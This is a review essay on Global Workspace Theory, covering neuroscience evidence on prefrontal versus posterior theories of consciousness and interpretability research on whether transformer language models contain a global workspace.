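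Hsieh and Tse (2009), in *Microsaccade Rate Varies with Subjective Visibility during Motion-Induced Blindness*, found that tiny jumps of the eye and blinks became less frequent before a dot vanished from view and more frequent around the time it reappeared. They warned that these movements, rather than the change in perception, might explain the changes in brain activity they saw at those moments. The same concern applies to recordings from an eye-movement area during this illusion, such as Libedinsky and Livingstone's.

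### Taking away the report

A monkey or person who reports a stimulus also has to make a decision, keep it in mind and prepare a movement, and the PFC contributes to all of these. No-report experiments are meant to separate these processes from perception. One design uses binocular rivalry between gratings that move in different directions. The eyes involuntarily follow the grating that the viewer perceives, so eye movements show researchers which one it is. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) recorded from the PFC of monkeys during this kind of rivalry, and a statistical classifier could identify the perceived direction from the neural activity alone.

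*Parallel and functionally segregated processing of task phase and conscious content* describes an earlier no-report experiment on cells in the lateral PFC that responded selectively to particular stimuli. Between 60 and 90 per cent of these cells followed what the monkey perceived rather than what was in front of its eyes. The comparable figure is about 20 per cent in V1 and about 90 per cent in the temporal lobe. Baars and colleagues don't cite this experiment, although it is stronger evidence than the FEF latencies because it comes from the disputed region and concerns the content of the percept.

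Results in people are less consistent. Kronemer, Morgan and colleagues (2022) used eye measurements to classify faces as seen or unseen, and found that activity in visual cortex and the FEF increased independently of report. The binocular rivalry experiment that Boly and colleagues cited suggests that prefrontal activity does depend on report, but Michel reports a plausible objection from Richard Passingham. The experiment compared rivalry with a replay in which the pictures physically changed, so if the PFC responds to every perceived change, the comparison subtracts its response. The method has also produced evidence against a prediction of GNW. The theory's proponents had treated the P3b, a late brain wave, as a mark of consciousness, but Pitts and colleagues found it only when a consciously perceived stimulus mattered to the task.

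### Block on decoding

*What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (Block, 2024) argues that successful decoding shows both too much and too little. Half of the argument is that removing the button press from an experiment doesn't stop subjects from thinking.

Decoding the content of an experience from the PFC shows more than prefrontal theories need. In computing, a pointer is a stored address that tells a program where to find some data. The PFC might likewise hold a pointer to a face represented in the fusiform gyrus, which other systems could use to retrieve the face. The PFC would then be essential even if researchers could decode nothing about the face from it, so a failure to decode would not refute GNW. Michel notes that workspace theorists have been ambiguous about whether the PFC holds the content itself or only a pointer to it. The "blackboard" programs that inspired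 Baars in 1988 copied information into a shared store, whereas recent GNW papers describe something closer to a router. GWD doesn't need the copy, because each receiving area uses a broadcast in its own way and the PFC need not keep every detail.

Decoding shows too little because it may pick up thoughts about the stimulus. Block calls this the bored monkey problem, because an animal with nothing else to do may think about which way the grating is moving. His best evidence comes from an experiment by Sergent and colleagues (2021), who played French vowels in noise while recording brain waves from the scalp. Near the threshold of hearing, widespread activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds was usually either present or absent, and it predicted whether participants reported the vowel. In other sessions the vowels were irrelevant, and the experimenters sometimes asked participants what was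 on their minds. Only 19 per cent of the answers were "the sound", and these tended to follow widespread activity. At some sound levels participants mostly gave other answers, although they could identify about 95 per cent of the vowels at those levels when that was their task. Block infers that they may have heard the vowels without the widespread activity, and that this activity would then reflect thinking about the sound.

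Defenders of the prefrontal view reply that thoughts are too irregular to explain the monkey data. Michel points out that a bored monkey would have to think specifically about the new direction at every switch, rather than, for example, about its next reward. Block answers that the categorisation might be automatic. This makes his explanation more plausible but harder to distinguish from the view he opposes. A workspace theorist can reasonably call a categorisation the broadcast itself if it occurs every time an animal sees something and makes the content available for further use.

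Block's case is stronger for very early signals. Researchers who showed ten pictures a second could decode them from PFC activity within 60 milliseconds. Block attributes this to a fast, unconscious first sweep of activity through the brain that helps direct attention. If he is right, this would also explain much of the early FEF activity.

### The Cogitate experiment

The largest direct test of GNW against IIT appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The Cogitate Consortium, which included proponents of both theories, fixed the predictions in advance and tested 256 participants. It recorded their brain activity with fMRI, with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, or, in epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the skull. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and pressed a button only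 for occasional targets.

| Question | GNW predicted | IIT predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content decodable? | PFC as well as visual areas | Posterior cortex, with no need for the PFC | Category in both; orientation of faces not in the PFC |
| How long does the activity last? | A burst at onset and another at offset | As long as the stimulus | Posterior activity tracked duration for category but not orientation; the PFC showed a burst at onset and generally none at offset |
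| Which areas synchronise? | PFC and visual areas, briefly | Areas within the posterior cortex, throughout | Some frontal–visual synchrony; no sustained posterior synchrony |

Both theories' failed predictions have possible explanations. For GNW, Block suggests that the PFC might represent a general category such as "face" and merely point to the details, or that finer recordings might yet reveal the orientation. The brief prefrontal burst is harder to explain, since participants kept looking at the picture for up to 1.5 seconds. Another group with a similar result considered whether perception consists of separate samples, each with its own short ignition. But viewers say they see the picture the whole time, and the theory has traditionally relied on such reports. In IIT's defense, the electrodes often undersample the occipital and parietal regions, as Stockart and colleagues note. This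 may well explain the missing synchrony, although the theory's proponents had accepted the method beforehand.

The experiment tests less of Baars's own theory. Every stimulus was clearly visible, so the consortium could not check the central prediction that a conscious stimulus evokes wider activity than a matched unconscious one. It also did not examine whether the source of a broadcast changes with its content. The timing is a mild problem for GWD. If a broadcast lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds, a person who looks at a face for 1.5 seconds should have about 7 to 15 broadcasts of it, but the prefrontal burst covers only the first few. Baars can say that the later ones no longer reach the PFC because the exchange has narrowed to other areas by then. His theory permits this but doesn't predict when it will happen.

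Some results of this kind could still count against GWT, even though it is neutral about location. Block (2019) described the front-versus-back debate as a surrogate for a deeper question, whether consciousness is cognitive or perceptual. GWT implies an answer to that question because it ties consciousness to the wide availability of a content. If visual cortex alone could sustain an experience without any broadcast, GWT would be wrong, whatever the role of the PFC.

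### Recordings from 2024 to 2026

The newest human recordings come closer to separating perception from report. Fang and colleagues (2024) showed faint gratings to patients with prefrontal electrodes and made them wait 650 milliseconds before they could prepare a response. The PFC still responded more strongly to gratings the patients saw than to those they missed, regardless of contrast. In a second study, response onset times in the lateral PFC formed an early and a late cluster. Fang and colleagues suggested that the early cluster reflects perception and the late one subsequent processing. The delay rules out movement preparation as an explanation for the activity, but the patients could still have been thinking about the grating.

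In their own experiment, Stockart and colleagues (2025) tested 29 patients on three tasks. They trained classifiers to distinguish seen from unseen faces when patients pressed a button immediately, and the classifiers also worked in every region tested when patients responded after a delay. In the third task patients gave no report, and the researchers used fainter and stronger faces as a stand-in for less and more visible ones. In this task the classifiers worked only in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, and not in the parietal or frontal cortex. This favours the back of the cortex for faces, though intensity is an imperfect substitute for visibility and the frontal result is another null finding. Albertini and colleagues (2025) studied touch in 30 patients and attributed the key role to the parietal operculum, a fold above the temporal lobe. Both GWD and a localist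 theory like Malach's would predict that the leading region differs between vision and touch.

The thalamus may act before the PFC. Fang and colleagues (2025) recorded from both in five patients and found that thalamic activity differed between seen and unseen gratings from about 200 milliseconds. The differences were earliest and strongest in the medial and intralaminar nuclei, and signals flowed mainly from these nuclei to the lateral PFC. Fang and colleagues propose that the nuclei gate perceptual consciousness. This agrees with Baars's insistence on treating the cortex and thalamus as one system, and it makes the lateral PFC look more like a receiver of visual content than its source. But the electrodes covered only the thalamus and the PFC, so the broadcast could have begun in visual cortex, as it would under GWD, and passed through the thalamus on its way to the PFC.

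## Which architectures count as workspaces

If a workspace needs no particular place in the brain, it may not need a brain. According to Baars and colleagues, "global workspace" began as a term in artificial intelligence for a short-lived memory that let many specialised programs cooperate on a problem. They credit the architecture to research groups led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field.

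Stan Franklin and his colleagues later brought the theory back into software with LIDA, a set of simulations that implements GWT. Baars and colleagues do not say in the article whether LIDA or any other machine is or could be conscious, so any conclusion about machines has to be inferred from what they write about brains.

The article doesn't list the conditions for having a workspace either, but its description implies four once location drops out:

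1. There are many specialists, and each works unconsciously.
2. Capacity is limited, so contents compete for entry.
3. The winning content goes out to the specialists in general, not just to those known to need it.
4. Signals return from the receivers to the source (reentrant signalling).

Reentrant signalling is the least secure of these. Baars and colleagues base it on the two-way connections of the cortico-thalamic system, which the 1988 theory didn't mention. Someone who holds only the 1988 theory could instead accept any arrangement in which one broadcast influences the next.

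### Whether a workspace needs metacognition

Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith proposed a further condition in 2019, in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*. A workspace combines information from sources that differ in reliability, such as a clear sound and a shape half seen in fog. To combine them sensibly, the system needs an estimate of how reliable each one is. Shea and Frith therefore argue that a broadcast must carry an estimate of confidence along with its content. This estimate is a form of metacognition because it is about the system's own representation, but a minimal one because it requires no deliberate reflection.

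Baars and colleagues reply that GWT already allows for two kinds of metacognition. In the conscious kind, people think about their own conscious experiences, as they do when editing a text. In the unconscious kind, a specialist monitors the workspace and interrupts if it detects a serious problem. For example, when someone looks at a sunlit bush, an unconscious snake detector, perhaps in the amygdalae, could receive the broadcast image and tell a real snake from the shadow of a branch. Any specialist that receives broadcasts can act as a monitor, so metacognition doesn't need its own system and is fairly easy to program in LIDA.

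Baars, Geld and Kozma also point out that people absorbed in an activity seem to reflect very little on it. A fire alarm can still interrupt them, which suggests that unconscious monitoring continues.

This is a good reply to the view that consciousness requires a separate faculty of self-reflection. It is a weaker reply to Shea and Frith, whose condition concerns the broadcast itself. They require a confidence estimate to arrive with the content, whereas the snake detector inspects the content after the broadcast. The snake detector is also a doubtful case of metacognition, since it mainly detects snakes. Absorption is not a counterexample to their condition either, because an absorbed climber may still weigh sights and sounds by their reliability. Metacognition in Baars's sense therefore need not be a fifth criterion, but a workspace might still need some measure of confidence to function.

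### Systems that qualify too easily

Criteria based on function may count too many things as workspaces. McFadden (2023), in *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, argues that the bloodstream would qualify, because it pools hormones and other signals from many sources and carries them to cells throughout the body. He says much the same of computer memory, the internet and the air that carries speech. He concludes that if having a workspace is enough for consciousness, GWT is "rampantly panpsychist". McFadden defends a rival theory, which places consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field, but his objection doesn't depend on that theory.

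Most of his examples fail at least one of the four criteria. Blood broadcasts, and organs respond with their own signals, but many substances circulate at once and none has to displace another. Computer memory holds vast numbers of items and delivers each one only to the program that requests it, so it has neither competition nor broadcast. The internet fails for similar reasons. The air is a harder case, because at a well-run meeting one person speaks at a time, everyone hears, and the replies shape what comes next. The meeting fails only the first criterion, because its specialists are conscious people. It would meet all four if unconscious programs took their places.

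Doerig and colleagues (2020) described a smaller network that is even harder to classify, with two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace. Requiring many specialists would exclude it. Albantakis (2025), who works on IIT, discusses the network in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* and objects that a minimum size is unscientific if its only purpose is to avoid an unwelcome result. The requirement has some basis in GWT, which started from a puzzle about a vast parallel system, but nobody has said how many specialists would be enough. Coherent activity would be an even looser test, since the grids of neuropercolation become coherent without carrying any content.

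A defender of GWT can respond by limiting the theory's scope. Under what Albantakis, following Jonathan Birch, calls the cautious interpretation, a broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans, but the theory implies nothing about other systems. The ambitious interpretation extends the theory to any system with competing modules and global broadcast, which may mean counting some very simple systems as conscious. The 2021 article is compatible with both interpretations.

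Another option is to estimate the probability that a system is conscious instead of applying a yes-or-no test. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combine 206 indicators under 13 views of consciousness, and treat each indicator as evidence that raises or lowers that probability. They found that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. Someone still has to decide how strictly to read each theory, and Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that every view on their list can be satisfied in fairly trivial ways.

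### The J-space of a language model

Nobody designed today's language models to have a workspace, so finding one in them would be more informative than finding one in LIDA. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for one, mainly in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A transformer is a network that processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which its layers read and update in turn. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a score for each possible next token.

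The researchers wanted to find the patterns in the stream that dispose the model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one average for each layer:

J = average of (change in the final layer at this or a later token ÷ small change in this layer at the current token)

A small change to one number in a middle layer affects the numbers in the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with an entry for every pair of numbers in the two layers. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over token positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying a layer's activity by the average, and then applying the model's usual final step, gives a ranked list of words. In a single text, a change might promote the word "Spanish" only because of something peculiar to that text. Averaging filters out such peculiarities and leaves a general disposition to say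 "Spanish" when the occasion arises.

Each token has its own pattern in each layer, and the J-space consists of all combinations of a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It has no units of its own, since the same numbers also carry everything else the model represents, and it accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in them. The J-space is a clearer case of a workspace without dedicated parts than anything yet found in the brain. But it has a rough location, because it works like a workspace only in the middle layers, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network.

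In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language. While the model processed a question or instruction about the passage, the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
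| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it included a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

In the first three rows, several processes received one content and each used it differently, as they should if it was broadcast. The last two tasks evidently relied on information outside the J-space. "Spanish" was present in the J-space during every kind of task, so a content's presence there doesn't show that a given process uses it. Broadcasting was also inconsistent. In a wider test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals or number words under 16 kinds of prompt. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

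In the ablation test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the model's ten most active patterns at each token across a range of layers, except those for words it was about to say. The heaviest version reduced accuracy nearly to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the workspace's function. These results fit GWT's division between flexible conscious processing and automatic unconscious processing.

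Estimates of capacity depend on whether one counts patterns or ideas. About 25 patterns are active at a time, but a single idea can involve several of them. After the model had read only the word "shark", the patterns for "whale" and "ocean" were also active. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six were detectable at any point across the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words on the list belonged to one category, nearly all of them were detectable within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached. The 25 patterns may therefore amount to a single theme, which is closer to the one content at a time that GWT predicts.

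### What the commentators concluded

Dehaene and Naccache, the founders of GNW, welcomed the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they require a conscious machine to have both global availability and self-monitoring. They conclude that the J-space provides global availability, and they see preliminary signs of self-monitoring. For instance, when the model is told to suppress a thought and fails, the word "damn" appears in the J-space.

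The J-space has no equivalent of the long-range neurons that give the PFC its importance in GNW, but Dehaene and Naccache call such details "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can achieve conscious processing. On this view, the PFC helps implement the workspace in human brains but is not part of the definition of a workspace, which is close to Baars's position.

They don't extend this tolerance to recurrence, and describe its near absence as "a key difference". Within a single pass through a transformer, signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones. Successive layers may serve some of the same functions as successive cycles in the brain. Each word the model writes also becomes input to the next pass, which creates a loop, but a narrow one, because only the chosen word returns to the first layer.

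Ignition is also uncertain. Dehaene and Naccache noted in a draft that the study didn't demonstrate it. The Anthropic team then reported a test in which they blended the input codes for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, activity changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other. This resembles the all-or-none side of ignition. The evidence for strong competition is weaker, because holding a concept in mind made the model only moderately worse at arithmetic.

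Anthropic published this commentary with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study the possibility of consciousness in AI. They separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
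- **Privileged stream:** these representations form a unified whole, for example because they share mechanisms for entry and influence.
- **GWT workspace:** the stream also has the structure that GWT describes, with specialised modules, a bottleneck, broadcast to every module, and selection that depends on what the workspace already contains.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set and suggestive evidence for a privileged stream. They worry that the J-space's wide influence may partly reflect how the researchers found it, because the Jacobian lens picks out patterns with large effects on later words. They also worry that the lens misses concepts with no single-token name, which could make the capacity look smaller than it is. The study provides no evidence of the separate modules expected in a full workspace, and without modules it is unclear what broadcasting to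 all of them would mean. Butlin and colleagues still accept the term "global workspace", partly because the modular picture may be an idealisation even of the brain.

This cautious assessment fits the evidence best, but it concerns only access consciousness. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness, because GWT is based on comparisons between conscious and unconscious states in humans and so may leave out conditions that every human meets, such as having a living body. The model's descriptions of its own experience don't settle whether it is phenomenally conscious. Ablating the J-space made them more mechanical, but it did the same to the model's descriptions of other people's experiences.

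The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and repeated some of the experiments on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate steps, but takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace. Nanda replicated the results of the tests with several languages and with misspelled words. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of experimental error or because the model was less capable.

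The most important result for GWT came from questions with an unstated intermediate step, where swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This could happen if the patterns for "France" and "Paris" are simply related. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Until someone repeats the test with harder ones, the replication is stronger evidence that other models have a J-space than that it plays a role in their reasoning.

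### Having a broadcast and using it

A system might also have a broadcast channel without using it as GWT requires. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, devised a test for this. They built a small language model in which one module knows who holds each object, another knows where each person is, and the two can communicate only through a shared workspace. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the first module's message with one from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They then ask where the football is:

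- "Room" means that the second module ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" means that it passed on an answer worked out elsewhere.
- "Hospital" means that it took Bill's name from the message and looked him up in its own memory, which is the use that GWT describes.

The model answered "hospital" in 97 per cent of cases. But when He and Wu compared two other workspace models that differed only in training data, one combined the message with its own knowledge and the other only passed on an answer. Accuracy and ablation gave the same results for both. Whether a system has a workspace in the full sense therefore depends on what it has learned as well as on its architecture. The Spanish-to-French swap looks more like the "hospital" result, because the researchers inserted "French" and the model supplied "Victor Hugo".

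He and Wu's model also brings back the problem of systems that qualify as workspaces too easily. It has four modules and 6.9 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Yet its modules compete for a limited channel, every module receives the broadcast, and each round of messages affects the next. Anyone who thinks a global workspace is sufficient for consciousness must either accept that this model is minimally conscious or explain what it lacks.

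The table below applies the four criteria, along with the condition from Butlin and colleagues that a workspace's current contents influence what enters it next. The verdicts on machines are inferences that the 2021 article doesn't draw, and the verdicts on LIDA assume that the software follows the theory it implements.

| Criterion | LIDA | Human brain under GNW | Transformer language model |
|---|---|---|---|
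| Many unconscious specialists | Yes, as separate programs | Yes, such as systems for vision, language and movement | Many circuits, but no clear evidence of separate modules |
| Limited capacity | Yes, by design | Yes, about one content at a time | Yes, but estimates range from one or two unrelated words per layer to 25 patterns |
| Broadcast | Yes; any broadcast can trigger other agents | Yes, through long-range neurons | Partly; J-space contents have wide but uneven influence |
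| Reentrant signalling | Probably, if agents' responses can enter later broadcasts | Yes, through loops within the cortex and with the thalamus | Not within a pass; only through the words the model writes |
| Current contents influence what enters next | Probably, by the same route | Yes; a content already in the workspace can delay or block another | Some evidence from multi-step reasoning, but the mechanism of entry is unknown |
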